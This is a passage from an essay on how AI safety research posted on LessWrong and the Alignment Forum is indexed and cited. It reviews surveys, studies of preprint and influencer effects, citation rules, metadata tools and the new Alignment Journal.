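If the first three premises are true, republication gets a work counted in the totals. Whether it also makes people cite the work more depends on premise 4. That premise is much harder to test, because nobody can observe how often a republished post would have been cited without its paper.

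### What surveys of AI safety research include

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers to find out which risks AI safety researchers work on. They searched Web of Science and Scopus on 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 candidates. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to contain a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with building, training, running or retiring an AI system. They found another 117 candidates by following citations from 11 influential papers, to catch important research that had not been through peer review.

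Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list the absence of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as a limitation of their review. They describe the forums as central to AI safety discussion in some communities, and think a truly comprehensive study would analyse them too.

Republishing a forum result would not have guaranteed it a place in this review. An arXiv preprint could enter mainly through the citation search, and a conference paper had to be in one of the two databases and match the search terms. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* has none of the three safety terms in its title, so the database search could have found it only if its abstract or keywords included one.

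A 2026 count of AI safety papers at ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML was stricter about venue. Its compilers had a language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 main-conference papers accepted since 2019, and it classified 2,328 (4.2%) as AI safety. The compilers acknowledge that they left out workshop papers, arXiv preprints, reports and blog posts, which make up a large part of safety research. The grokking paper could be in their total, but Manheim and Garrabrant's Goodhart paper could not, because it never went beyond arXiv.

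The conference count probably leaves out more work in some subjects than in others. Of the 2,328 papers, 657 are on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, and 27 are on agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and choose. In Kirchner and colleagues' collection, theoretical topics were more common on the Alignment Forum than on arXiv, so a reader who judged the field by its conference papers would see little of what many forum authors work on.

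The Research Almanac, a free website from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), shows research trends in fields such as AI safety. According to ETO's *Documentation*, it covers only English-language research in the Merged Academic Corpus, which ETO assembles from many scholarly datasets. Posting a result on a public website is therefore not enough for it to be included. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes an update that extended the data only to 2024, so even a paper in the corpus may have to wait to be included.

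Users of the Almanac can also limit some charts to the most cited 10% of each year's articles. If the corpus held two records for a republished work, citation splitting could keep the work out of that group. ETO merges records from its different sources but warns that this may introduce errors.

One survey, Riedel and Deibel's 2020 TAI Safety Bibliographic Database, did collect forum posts. It covered research on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that could change society profoundly, and included 161 forum posts: 106 from the Alignment Forum, 38 from LessWrong and 17 from the EA Forum. But Riedel and Deibel left web content out of their quantitative analysis because it was hard to cover comprehensively. They also had no citation counts for the posts, and their team suggested using comments and upvotes instead.

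Riedel and Deibel found fewer technical safety papers from 2020 than from 2019 and could not explain the drop. They suggested, among other possibilities, that researchers had moved from papers to blog posts. Because their analysis left out posts, they could not distinguish such a move from a real decline in research.

| Survey | Forum post | arXiv preprint | Conference paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | No | Mainly through the citation search | If it is in the databases and matches the search |
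| 2026 conference count | No | No | If it is from ICLR, NeurIPS or ICML |
| Research Almanac | Only if it is in the corpus | Only if it is in the corpus | Only if it is in the corpus |
| Riedel and Deibel's analysis | No | If a safety organisation supported it | If a safety organisation supported it |

These surveys mostly support the premise that only formal papers count, but they differ on which papers those are. An author who puts a forum post on arXiv may be counted in one survey but not in another. Kirchner and colleagues copied posts directly from the Alignment Forum, which shows that a survey can include them.

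### Getting into an index without a paper

Most forum posts have no record in Google Scholar, but some do, and it may be easy to add more. In the comments on *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*, the owner of gwern.net described getting that site into Google Scholar without republishing anything, by adding a short set of tags to each page's source code. The tags give the page's title, author, date and address in a form that software can read. The owner had copied them from the websites of Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer, because Google Scholar already listed those sites, and didn't know which tags were necessary.

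In the discussion Yalvacer started, a commenter saw no harm in providing such metadata for every LessWrong post. The commenter argued that Google Scholar already handles hundreds of millions of items, so another 100,000 would hardly matter, and that uncited posts would do no damage.

Forum posts therefore seem to lack records largely because of how the websites present them, and developers could change that by adding tags, without any author writing a paper. But tags would help only with indexes that search the open web. The conference count and surveys limited to peer-reviewed research would still exclude the posts.

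### A new record can hide what the work gained

Republication creates a record that attracts citations, as it did for the grokking paper, but some of these citations might otherwise have gone to the forum post.

Suppose a post receives 10 citations a year and then appears on arXiv. In the following year, 12 papers cite the preprint and one other paper cites the post. An index with no record of the post shows a rise from zero to 12, but the work's annual total has risen only from 10 to 13. Up to nine of the preprint's 12 citations may be displaced citations, which the work would have received without the preprint.

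The citation count on a preprint's record cannot show how much the authors gained by publishing it. Measuring that gain requires citation counts for every version before and after republication, and an estimate of how many citations the post would have received without republication.

### Why republished posts might have more citations

Even if republication had no effect on citations, republished posts would probably have more of them than other posts, because authors are more likely to spend weeks turning a post into a paper if readers liked it or the result seems important. arXiv's moderators and conference reviewers then reject some of what authors submit. A simple comparison between republished posts and the rest would therefore mostly compare stronger research with weaker research.

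The paper may also contain research that the post did not, as the grokking paper does, and some of its citations may be for that research. A longer forum post with the same research might have attracted some of those citations too.

New coauthors bring their own contacts and future papers. *A Toy Model of Universality*, one of the ten papers in the grokking sample, has three authors, including Nanda and Lawrence Chan, who joined Nanda for the grokking paper. A self-citation like this may be reasonable, but it doesn't show that republication reached anyone new.

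The number of papers that could cite a result has also grown quickly. According to the 2026 conference count, ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML accepted 48 AI safety papers in 2022 and 744 in 2025. A result from 2022 could therefore gain far more citations in its third year than in its first, even if the same share of papers cited it.

Wider visibility, the benefit Brauner emphasised, is the explanation that supports the fourth premise. People who never read LessWrong may find the preprint and cite a result they would otherwise have missed.

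### Studies of early preprints

No published study has measured the effect of republishing forum posts. The closest research is about authors who already intend to write a conference paper and have to decide when to put it on arXiv.

In *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints*, Feldman, Lo and Ammar (2018) studied 4,392 papers published at 16 leading computer science conferences between 2007 and 2016, all of which were also on arXiv. Some had been posted there before the conference accepted them, and others afterward. Because exact acceptance dates were often unavailable, they used 28 days after the submission deadline as the dividing line.

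Feldman and colleagues then modelled how many citations each paper received in the calendar year after the conference:

expected citations = exp(w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a fact about the paper, such as its conference, the highest h-index among its authors or the time it had spent on arXiv. Each w measures how strongly that fact is associated with citations. For early posting, x is 1 if the paper was posted early and 0 otherwise, and the estimated w is 0.5029. Since exp(0.5029) is about 1.65, early posting was associated with about 65% more citations, with a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 94%.

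The association was stronger, at 75%, for citations that Feldman and colleagues classified as influential. These citations came from papers that shared no author with the cited paper and visibly relied on it, for example by mentioning it at least three times.

Feldman and colleagues stress that this result is not causal. They had no measure of a paper's quality or its authors' institutions, and confident authors with strong results may be quicker to post them. Time on arXiv had no clear association with citations once the model included early posting. A head start is therefore a less likely explanation, but differences in quality could still explain the result.

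Elazar and colleagues studied early posting at ICLR using 10,297 submissions, including rejected ones. Their main outcome was acceptance, not citations. They matched each of 1,486 papers that were on arXiv before the review deadline with a similar paper that was not, using 18 characteristics, including topic, length, year and the authors' earlier citations.

Within three years, the early papers had about 2.13 times as many citations as their matches. Elazar and colleagues took this as a sign that the early papers were better in ways the matching had missed, and they used the gap in citations to correct the gap in acceptance:

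effect = (gap in acceptance) − (gap in being highly cited)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ICLR accepts 45% of the early papers and 35% of their matches, a gap of ten percentage points. Suppose also that 57% of the early papers and 50% of the matches later become highly cited, a gap of seven points. The method attributes seven of the ten points to quality and the other three to early posting. The real correction worked the same way. In seven of the nine versions of the analysis, it reduced an apparent advantage of about ten points to less than four points. The result was not statistically significant in four of the nine versions.

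The correction works only if early posting does not itself increase citations. Elazar and colleagues defend this assumption partly by arguing that their way of counting citations removes the early papers' head start, but they acknowledge that nobody can check the assumption. Their study can't show that arXiv has no effect on citations, because it assumes this.

The two teams explain a similar pattern differently, and neither team's data show which explanation is right. Feldman and colleagues consider a benefit from early exposure a serious possibility, while Elazar and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the papers themselves.

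### Papers that influencers share

Visibility is easier to study when someone draws attention to a paper that is already public. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied papers shared on X (formerly Twitter) by Aran Komatsuzaki and a user known as AK, who both have large audiences and regularly post about new machine learning preprints. Half the papers they shared had been on arXiv for less than 24 hours.

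The team matched each shared paper with another from the same year and venue, on a similar topic and with similarly prominent authors. This gave 6,890 matched papers for AK and 955 for Komatsuzaki. The median paper shared by AK had 24 citations, compared with 14 for the matched papers. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12.

AK and Komatsuzaki may just be good at choosing papers. To check this, Weissburg and colleagues compared the conference review scores of 939 pairs and found no significant difference. They then applied Elazar and colleagues' method with the roles reversed, using citations as the outcome and review scores as the measure of quality. Before this correction, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely to have more citations than the median paper and nine points more likely to be in the top tenth. The corrected effects were smaller but still significant.

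This is better evidence for a visibility effect than the studies of early preprints provide, but it depends heavily on review scores. Reviewers often disagree and may miss the qualities that make a paper popular. Scores were available for only 13% of the pairs. Weissburg and colleagues cite randomised trials by two earlier teams that found no significant effect of tweets on citations, although machine learning researchers may use X more than the people in those trials did.

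| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman and colleagues | Posting on arXiv before or after acceptance | Citations in the next calendar year | 65% more for early papers |
| Elazar and colleagues | Posting on arXiv before the review deadline or not | Acceptance at ICLR | Under 4 points in seven of nine analyses |
| Weissburg and colleagues | Shared by an influencer or not | Citations | Median of 24 against 14, and 31 against 12 |

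None of these studies includes work that appeared only on a forum. Every paper in Feldman and colleagues' data reached both arXiv and a conference, and every paper in Elazar and colleagues' data was an ICLR submission. Weissburg and colleagues found their shared papers through links to arXiv or to the paper pages of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. The studies compare ways of publicising existing papers, so they don't address a forum author's decision about whether to write a paper.

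A preprint's effect on citations could be larger or smaller for a forum post than for a conference paper. A post with no record in Google Scholar has more to gain than a paper that will soon appear in conference proceedings. But many of the people most likely to cite an alignment result already read the forums, so the preprint may reach few new readers who would use it.

If the influencer effect is real, arXiv may still help forum authors reach that audience. Weissburg and colleagues selected AK and Komatsuzaki partly because they shared new arXiv preprints. A forum post without a preprint would be much less likely to benefit from such accounts. Nanda's impression that attention on Twitter had mattered much more than academic publication is consistent with this, though the attention could have come from his own followers.

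### Whether the preprint or the conference matters more

Republication usually has two steps, arXiv and then a conference, and a forum author may take only the first.

Feldman and colleagues' study comes closest to isolating the effect of arXiv, because conferences accepted all the papers in it. The 65% difference is therefore associated with when authors posted the preprint, not with acceptance. But preprints that later become conference papers may do better than those that don't, so the result might not apply to work that stays on arXiv.

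The evidence about conferences is weaker. According to *ICLR, NeurIPS & ICML Conference Analysis*, a statistical summary on a personal website, papers chosen for oral presentations typically have the most citations, followed by spotlight papers and then posters. This could be because a better place in the programme brings more readers, but it could equally be because reviewers recognise papers that people would have cited anyway.

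A better test would compare pairs of ICLR submissions with nearly the same review scores, where the conference accepted one paper and rejected the other. This is possible because ICLR publishes the reviews of rejected submissions. If both papers were already on arXiv, a later difference in citations would be fairly good evidence that acceptance affects citations.

Some forum research has gained citations with only a preprint. Manheim reported 57 for the Goodhart paper, so it did not need a conference to be cited. Conference acceptance might still have brought more citations, and the paper would have needed it to be included in the 2026 conference count.

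### The logit lens

Researchers also cite forum posts that their authors never turned into papers. The clearest example is nostalgebraist's 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*, which researchers have credited for the logit lens for years.

Belrose and colleagues cite the post and list four papers from 2022 and 2023 that used the technique. One team used it to study how language models learn from a few examples in a prompt, and the other three used it to interpret a model's weights directly. Kongmanee (2025) also cites the post in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement*, and applies the logit lens to GPT-2 to examine how the model's predictions change when the useful information moves to a different place in a long prompt.

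People also credit the post in places that citation indexes usually ignore. An online teaching chapter from Bau Lab, a university group that studies how neural networks work, describes the "anonymous blog post" as the first attempt to interpret the internals of a GPT-like model. *J-Lens*, a LessWrong post about a failed replication, explains the logit lens and attributes it to nostalgebraist.

These examples show that academic authors do cite the post directly, but the sample is too small and hand-picked to show how often. No one appears to have published a dated count of the post's citations.

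The logit lens post has advantages that most forum posts lack. The method is simple, has a memorable name and works on models that anyone can download. nostalgebraist supplied a notebook that let readers try it immediately, and in May 2021 added another for models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. People who used the method needed something to cite, and for a long time there was no paper to cite instead.

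It is also an example people remember because it succeeded. Many other unrepublished posts may have been equally useful but received no citations, and nobody would choose them as counterexamples. One success proves that a post can have academic influence without becoming a paper, but it is weak evidence of how likely a typical post is to do so.

A preprint in 2020 might have brought nostalgebraist more citations, or brought them sooner. Some readers may know the logit lens post only because Belrose and colleagues discussed it in their tuned lens paper. The original result may therefore have gained some of the visibility of a paper without nostalgebraist writing one.

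### The "Publish or perish" debate

The arguments on LessWrong are mostly about influence rather than citation totals. In *Publish or perish*, Krueger argued that forum authors were losing readers they didn't know about, some of whom might have valuable expertise. He suggested that funders should require researchers to produce work that academics can easily read and assess.

Several commenters described experiences that supported his view. One had shown LessWrong articles to people in machine learning, who typically answered that they had never heard of the author or couldn't judge an argument with so little code and mathematics. Another, a machine learning researcher with an academic background, often found LessWrong research harder to understand than academic papers and had heard the same from colleagues. If such reactions are common, a well-written preprint would reach readers who would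 not have made the effort to understand the post.

One supporter said that an author who published only on LessWrong would definitely get fewer citations and less recognition, and that others might take the ideas. This nearly matches the fourth premise, but the commenter gave no figures.

On the other side, a researcher who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong thought other fields should copy the Alignment Forum. This person argued that experts discuss journal articles in private, while forum comments let everyone see the analysis, and that waiting for referees slows the exchange of ideas. Another alignment researcher, who had reached neuroscientists without publishing any peer-reviewed neuroscience papers, was confident that many more of them knew the work than would have if the same effort had gone into papers. This researcher had also met authors who said that hardly anyone else had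 read their published papers closely.

A reply to the second researcher pointed out that most people contact experts less actively. Early-career researchers may find it hard to get attention without a publication record. The objection seems fair, because an unknown author has fewer other ways to appear credible than someone with a doctorate and good contacts, who may lose little by staying on the forum.

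The two sides also disagreed about incentives. One commenter argued that publication is a public good because most of the benefit goes to other people, so authors who consider only their own interests will publish too little. The researcher who worked with neuroscientists replied that academics already win jobs and grants by publishing, which leads them to follow fashions, exaggerate their results and split them into too many papers. Both could be right, since forum authors supported by alignment funders may have too little reason to publish formally, while university researchers may have too much.

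Krueger also speculated that avoiding formal publication protects researchers from competition, since outsiders have to talk to them to enter the area. Others found this implausible because anyone can read a public forum post. They thought authors meant what they said about how much time formal publication takes. Krueger replied that he was describing the behaviour's effect, not accusing anyone of bad motives.

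If the time spent on conference papers halves some researchers' output, as one commenter feared, each work would need more than twice as many citations for their total to rise. The 65% difference that Feldman and colleagues found would be too small, even if it were causal and applied to forum posts. Posting only on arXiv takes less time, so a smaller gain could make it worthwhile.

Citations may also be a poor measure of what the commenters care about. Part of the thread discussed the economist Robin Hanson, who had about 100 academic publications, two major books and roughly 3,000 blog posts. A long-time reader thought the blog posts were obviously the most influential and doubted that even one in 100 people strongly affected by Hanson could name his first article on prediction markets. Another commenter answered that Hanson used the blog to develop ideas more rigorously elsewhere, so the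 posts and the publications can't be judged separately.

### How to test the effect on citations

A before-and-after study could test whether republication brings citations that a work would not have received anyway. It would follow republished posts and similar posts that nobody republished, and compare how their citations changed:

1. List research posts from the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, including ones with few readers.
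2. Identify which posts have a preprint or conference version, and record the date when each version appeared.
3. Match each republished post with others of similar age, topic and length, whose authors had similar publication records. The matched posts should also have had similar karma and citations before the preprint appeared.
4. Search the full text of papers for every title and web address of each work, and count each citing paper once.
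5. Compare the change in citations for the republished works with the change for their matches.

The calculation in the last step is

effect = (R_after − R_before) − (M_after − M_before)

where R is the average number of citations a year for the republished works, counting all their versions, and M is the average for the matched posts. Suppose the republished works go from two citations a year to 12, and the matched posts go from two to five. The republished works gained ten, but the matched posts gained three without any republication, so the estimated effect is seven. The matched posts are necessary because the whole field is growing.

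The researchers should also count citations to the post and the paper separately. If the paper gained citations only as fast as the post lost them, republication would mainly be shifting citations from the post to the paper. If the post's citations held steady while the paper added many more, the paper would probably be reaching new readers.

Authors often republish too soon for a good comparison of citations before and after. The gap between post and preprint was about five months for the grokking analysis and about three months for activation addition and the Goodhart taxonomy. Few people can read a post, do research based on it and publish a paper in that time, so the count before republication will often be close to zero. Works with a longer gap would be more informative, such as Joe Carlsmith's report on whether AI systems might seek power, which reached arXiv more than a year after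 its first publication.

Dates could introduce another error. Riedel and Deibel dated preprints by their first appearance but published articles by their publication date, and warned that an article published long after it first appeared would seem to have unusually many citations for its age. A study of forum posts should measure age from the date the post went online.

Matching also can't remove every difference between the groups, because an author may know that an idea is promising before the post earns much karma. Posts that arXiv rejected, such as Steven Byrnes's *Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, would make a useful extra comparison, since their authors also thought them worth republishing. But there may be too few of them for reliable statistics, and arXiv may have rejected them for reasons that also affect citations.

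Random assignment would deal with this problem directly. Feldman and colleagues and Elazar and colleagues both called for randomised trials of early posting on arXiv. For forum posts, a funder could offer free help with writing and formatting, invite authors to nominate their posts, and choose among suitable nominations by lottery. Researchers would then compare all the winning posts with all the losing ones, including those that never became finished papers, because dropping those would bring back the selection bias that the lottery was meant to remove.

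To isolate the effect of the preprint, the helpers would have to change the format without adding experiments or coauthors. A second group could receive the same editing but publish the improved text only on the forum. If the arXiv group then gained more citations, the difference would be due to where the work appeared, not how good it was.

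## Which version to cite, and ways to keep citations together

Someone who wants to credit the grokking analysis can cite the forum post, the arXiv preprint or the ICLR paper. Conferences and style manuals give some guidance on which to prefer, but most of it concerns preprints rather than forum posts.

### Three positions

One position is to cite the post because it came first. This credits the people who had the idea and dates it correctly. Citing the May 2023 post on activation addition, for example, avoids the preprint's misleading 2024 date. Readers can also see what objections others raised in the post's public comments.

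Others would cite the latest reviewed version, because referees have checked it and the authors have often corrected it. Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, defended this view in a 2018 post on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. He worried that references to early versions spread mistakes and make it hard for authors to count all their citations. His example was HTSeq, a tool for analysing genetic sequencing data, whose authors posted a preprint in February 2014 and published a journal article in January 2015. Davis found 27 citations to the preprint in Web of Science, 16 of them from 2015 or later. He suspected that people were using old downloads or copying old references.

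The HTSeq article had 2,304 citations, so the preprint received only about 1% of the total. Some commenters thought this was too little to worry about, but the problem is larger in machine learning, as Donner's figures for *RoBERTa* show.

The third position is to cite both versions, so that the people who had the idea and the people who tested it all get credit. However, readers may mistake the two references for independent results unless the citing author explains that one is an earlier version of the other.

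### Existing rules

The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs several conferences on language processing, has unusually detailed citation rules. Authors must credit any work that influenced them, whatever form it appeared in. If a refereed publication has replaced a preprint, they should cite the publication "in addition to or instead of" the preprint, so they should not cite the preprint alone.

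It is less clear whether a forum post counts as a preprint. ACL's anonymity rules define a preprint as any non-refereed paper posted online. A research post probably fits, though someone could object that a post isn't a paper.

ACL is more lenient about missed unreviewed work. It asks reviewers to mention a missing preprint but not penalise the authors, especially if the preprint is recent or has few citations. This could keep the citation counts of forum posts low. If an index misses most of a post's citations, the post looks obscure, and later authors have a better excuse for overlooking it.

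Style manuals put more weight on what the author read. The University of Melbourne Library's *Advance online publication*, a guide to American Psychological Association (APA) style, says authors should cite the version they used when several exist. Royal Roads University's APA guide adds that it is best to work with the final published version. Someone who learned of a result from a forum post can follow ACL and APA guidance by also reading the paper and citing both the post and the paper.

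### Three difficult cases

Anyone who relies on a claim that appears in the post but not in the paper has to cite the post, because a reader who checks the paper won't find the claim. It is still worth asking why the paper leaves it out, since referees may have found a mistake or the authors may simply have run out of space. One commenter on Davis's article gave length limits as a reason a preprint can be more useful than the published version.

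The choice is also difficult when the versions have different authors. Garrabrant wrote the Goodhart post alone, while Manheim is the first author of the paper. Citing only the post leaves out Manheim's additions, but citing only "Manheim and Garrabrant" may suggest that Manheim devised the taxonomy. Similarly, citing only the grokking post leaves out Chan, Smith and Steinhardt. Citing both versions is fairest in these cases, at least at first mention.

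In an anonymous submission, authors may want to cite their own post without revealing who they are. ICML 2026 instructs authors to refer to their earlier work in the third person where possible, and to explain how the submission differs from any published paper it substantially overlaps with. The NeurIPS 2026 template also requires the third person for published work. Authors can cite their less widely available papers under the name "A. Anonymous" and attach an anonymised copy. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, tells authors not to cite the arXiv version of their submission.

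Citing the post in the third person works well if the submission is a successor work, but badly if it is another version of the post, because the authors would be crediting their main result to someone else and reviewers could reasonably ask what was new. Citing the post as by "A. Anonymous" doesn't hide much either if a web search for the result brings it up. When the submission is another version of the post, authors should leave the citation out during review, if the conference allows it, and add it after acceptance.

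Authors who leave a forum post out of their references to stay anonymous during review may forget to add it afterwards. For deadlines before 12 January 2024, ACL required authors to declare any preprint with their names on it when they submitted, but told them not to cite it. A conference could collect similar declarations about forum posts and use them to remind authors to add the missing reference before publication.

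A sensible default is to cite the version one used, plus the latest reviewed version if there is one. Authors who used only the paper can also cite the post to credit the original idea or show when it first appeared.

### A note on the post

The EQUATOR Network (2022), which promotes good reporting of health research, describes recommendations for medical journals that say a preprint must point readers to the journal article once the article is published. Nanda and Lieberum voluntarily added a similar note to their grokking post.

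A note takes a minute to write and helps anyone who visits the page, but people who copy the reference from another paper won't see it, and an index may not record it because it is ordinary text. bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, is more thorough. It links each preprint to the published article when it finds one, and sends the match to Crossref, an agency that registers DOIs, so that software can use it. Some authors were still citing the HTSeq preprint three years after the article came out.

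A note on the post directing readers to the paper reduces splitting because future citations go to the paper instead, but some of these will be displaced citations. The paper can partly make up for this by citing the post, though the grokking paper does not.

### Page tags, merging and BibTeX

Gwern got his site, gwern.net, into Google Scholar by using hidden page tags such as `citation_title` and `citation_author`. LessWrong could automatically add the same tags to every post. Google Scholar would then not have to infer the title, as it apparently did with EA Forum posts.

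Metadata tags can give a post its own Google Scholar record, but they don't link it to the paper. Citations that Google Scholar used to miss would then count, but separately from the paper's. This is still an improvement, because people can see both lists of citing papers and combine them. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum would need to put the same address in the tags for a shared post, or Google Scholar might create two records for it.

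Authors can merge the post's record with the paper's by hand, as Gwern periodically does with records that Google Scholar has separated. Merging takes continued attention and doesn't affect counts in other indexes. A pseudonymous author may not want a public profile that connects their posts with papers under their real name.

In 2026 a LessWrong user asked for a tool that would export references in BibTeX, the format in which many LaTeX users store them. MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, already has one. An entry for the logit lens post might look like this, with the web address added:

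```
@misc{nostalgebraist2020,
  author = {nostalgebraist},
  title = {interpreting {GPT}: the logit lens},
  year = {2020},
  howpublished = {LessWrong}
}
```

If everyone copied the same entry, references to the post would agree on its title, author and year, and software could match them more easily. One user thought the lack of a tool to provide such an entry was a significant reason policy reports ignore forum research. That is only an impression, and the lack of peer review is probably a bigger reason. Another user offered to review and accept the code for the tool if somebody wrote it.

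In an earlier discussion, a commenter pointed out that an export would be much less useful unless Google Scholar also indexed the posts. Usernames are another limitation, and one suggestion was to tell authors that people are more likely to cite them if they post under their real names.

The developers would also have to decide which citation the tool should export for a republished post. The grokking post currently recommends citing the preprint, so always exporting the post would contradict that advice. Always exporting the paper would shift citations away from the post. The tool could offer both entries, with a line explaining that they are versions of one work.

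### DOIs for posts

Rogue Scholar, an archive for academic blogs, assigns DOIs to individual posts. For example, *The case for citation count ranges*, a post from the research blog Leiden Madtrics, has a Rogue Scholar page with a DOI, PDF copies and separate dates for publication and the latest update.

With a DOI, software can match a reference to a post even if the author later changes the title. Readers can also use the archived copy if the original website disappears. A LessWrong commenter doubted that posts needed DOIs, since a reference with the title, link and authors was enough. That is true for a person looking for the post, but less true for an index that has to match thousands of references.

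Giving the post a DOI would solve only part of the problem, because the paper would have a different one. Someone would still have to register the connection between them, as bioRxiv does for preprints and articles. References written before the post had a DOI would also lack it.

### Tools that replace old references

Bloch and colleagues' tool for finding published versions also produces a BibTeX entry that authors can use to replace the preprint in a bibliography. The tool occasionally returns a wrong match, so its developers recommend it for individual references that a person reviews and consider it less suitable for bulk use.

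Publishers could do something similar for every paper they print. In the comments on Davis's article, a member of the bioRxiv team suggested that journals use Crossref's links to find references to preprints, then ask the author whether to update them. Others warned against replacing references automatically, because the published version may not contain the claim the author cited. An editor would have to read both versions to check.

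These tools can tidy citation counts but hide when a result first appeared. For example, replacing Cunningham and colleagues' preprint with the ICLR version changes the work's date from 2023 to 2024. Authors can avoid this by keeping the first date in the reference, as in "ICLR 2024, first posted in 2023".

Replacing preprint references also does little for forum posts, because Bloch and colleagues' tool needs an arXiv number, which posts don't have. The tool can help combine citations to the preprint and the conference paper, but citations to the post remain separate.

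### Showing more than one count

Citation indexes could make splitting visible by showing a range, as *The case for citation count ranges* proposes. The range would run from the citation count for one version to the count for all versions. Users could also check the original references behind each count for mistakes.

For Clausewitz's *On War*, the range would run from 43, the number of works that accurately cite the original edition, to 1,487, the number that recognisably cite any edition or translation. For the invented work with 20 citations to its post and a true total of 120, the post's record would show "20 to 120". The index would still need data on which records are versions of the same work.

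### Would indexing give posts too much authority?

A forum post with a DOI and a citation count may look peer-reviewed. Preprints have already caused similar confusion. Davis noticed that Google's first search suggestion for bioRxiv was "biorxiv impact factor", although impact factors measure journals and bioRxiv isn't one. The user who requested the BibTeX tool thought most AI posts on LessWrong were unfit to cite in policy reports, and wondered whether Google Scholar should index only curated posts.

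If Google Scholar counted the references inside forum posts, authors could also inflate their citation counts by writing many posts that cite their own papers.

The main reply is that an index record shows only that a document exists and who has cited it. Google Scholar already lists preprints without endorsing them. Under ACL's author guidelines, authors should cite relevant research that appears sound even if nobody has reviewed it. Leaving posts out of an index hides that credit without making the research more reliable. Labels can reduce the confusion. The recommendations described by the EQUATOR Network require authors who cite a preprint to include the word "preprint" in both the text and the reference list. Authors could use "forum post" in the same way.

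This reply works better for people who follow references than for people who look only at citation totals. A hiring committee that sees a single h-index can't tell how much of it comes from forum posts, so a citation index that includes posts should let users count them separately.

### The Alignment Journal

Since March 2026, a group of alignment researchers has been building the Alignment Journal, which would provide the missing review. One of its two managing editors is Jess Riedel, who helped compile the 2020 bibliography that left forum posts out of its quantitative analysis. In April, the journal's founders said that forum feedback is fast but very uneven, and that all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert review. The journal pays its reviewers and publishes a reviewer's summary with every paper. The founders want these summaries to explain how a paper relates to earlier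 research, so a summary could credit the original forum post.

The Alignment Journal began by inviting selected authors to submit. On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that the journal was open for submissions. At that time, its home page listed four papers under review and none published. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three.

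A forum post alone can't be submitted to the Alignment Journal, which requires a manuscript to be on arXiv or one of four other repositories already, with the authors' names on it. The editors make exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate repository doesn't accept. This could help with computer science position papers, since arXiv doesn't accept those before peer review. But most forum authors who publish in the journal will have to create two new versions of their work, one for the repository and one for the journal.

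The journal is archival, so its article becomes the permanent version of record and authors can't publish the same work in another journal or conference. Preprints are exempt. The policy doesn't mention forum posts, but an earlier post should not be an obstacle, since it is neither a journal article nor a conference paper.

Authors may also submit an expanded version of a workshop or conference paper if they cite the original and add substantial new material. Extra background or proofs omitted from the original are not enough. The editors could easily extend the citation requirement to earlier forum posts, which would give every republished post at least one formal citation, from its own paper.

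The founders argued in April that fast review would help "avoid citation fragmentation", and they hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission. If the final article appears before many people have cited the preprint, most citations can go to the article. This only works if authors submit soon after first posting the result, and it doesn't change the citations that older posts already have. The journal will give every article a DOI, but selective indexes such as Web of Science may not cover it immediately.

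The journal's scope also limits which posts it can help. Its editors want theorems, formal frameworks and precise conceptual arguments, and they normally reject interpretability findings without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. The Goodhart taxonomy would plausibly fit, and one of the four papers under review in October covered the dangers of optimising an imperfect measure of human values. Activation addition is mainly an experimental technique, so a paper on it would probably still have to go to a machine learning conference.
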